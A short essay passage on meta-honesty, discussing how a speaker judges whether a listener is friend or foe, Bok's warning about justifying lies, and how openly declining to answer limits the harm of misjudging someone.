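Harry had explained that he would speak more freely to someone who wanted to work with him than to someone investigating him. This is sensible, because an answer detailed enough to help a friend may also help an enemy, but it requires him to judge which one he is talking to. Bok warned that people who think poorly of their listeners find it easy to justify lying to them. Meta-honesty reduces the harm from misjudging a listener. If the householder mistakes a worried friend for the murderer's accomplice and declines to discuss her policy, the friend at least knows that she has refused to answer.
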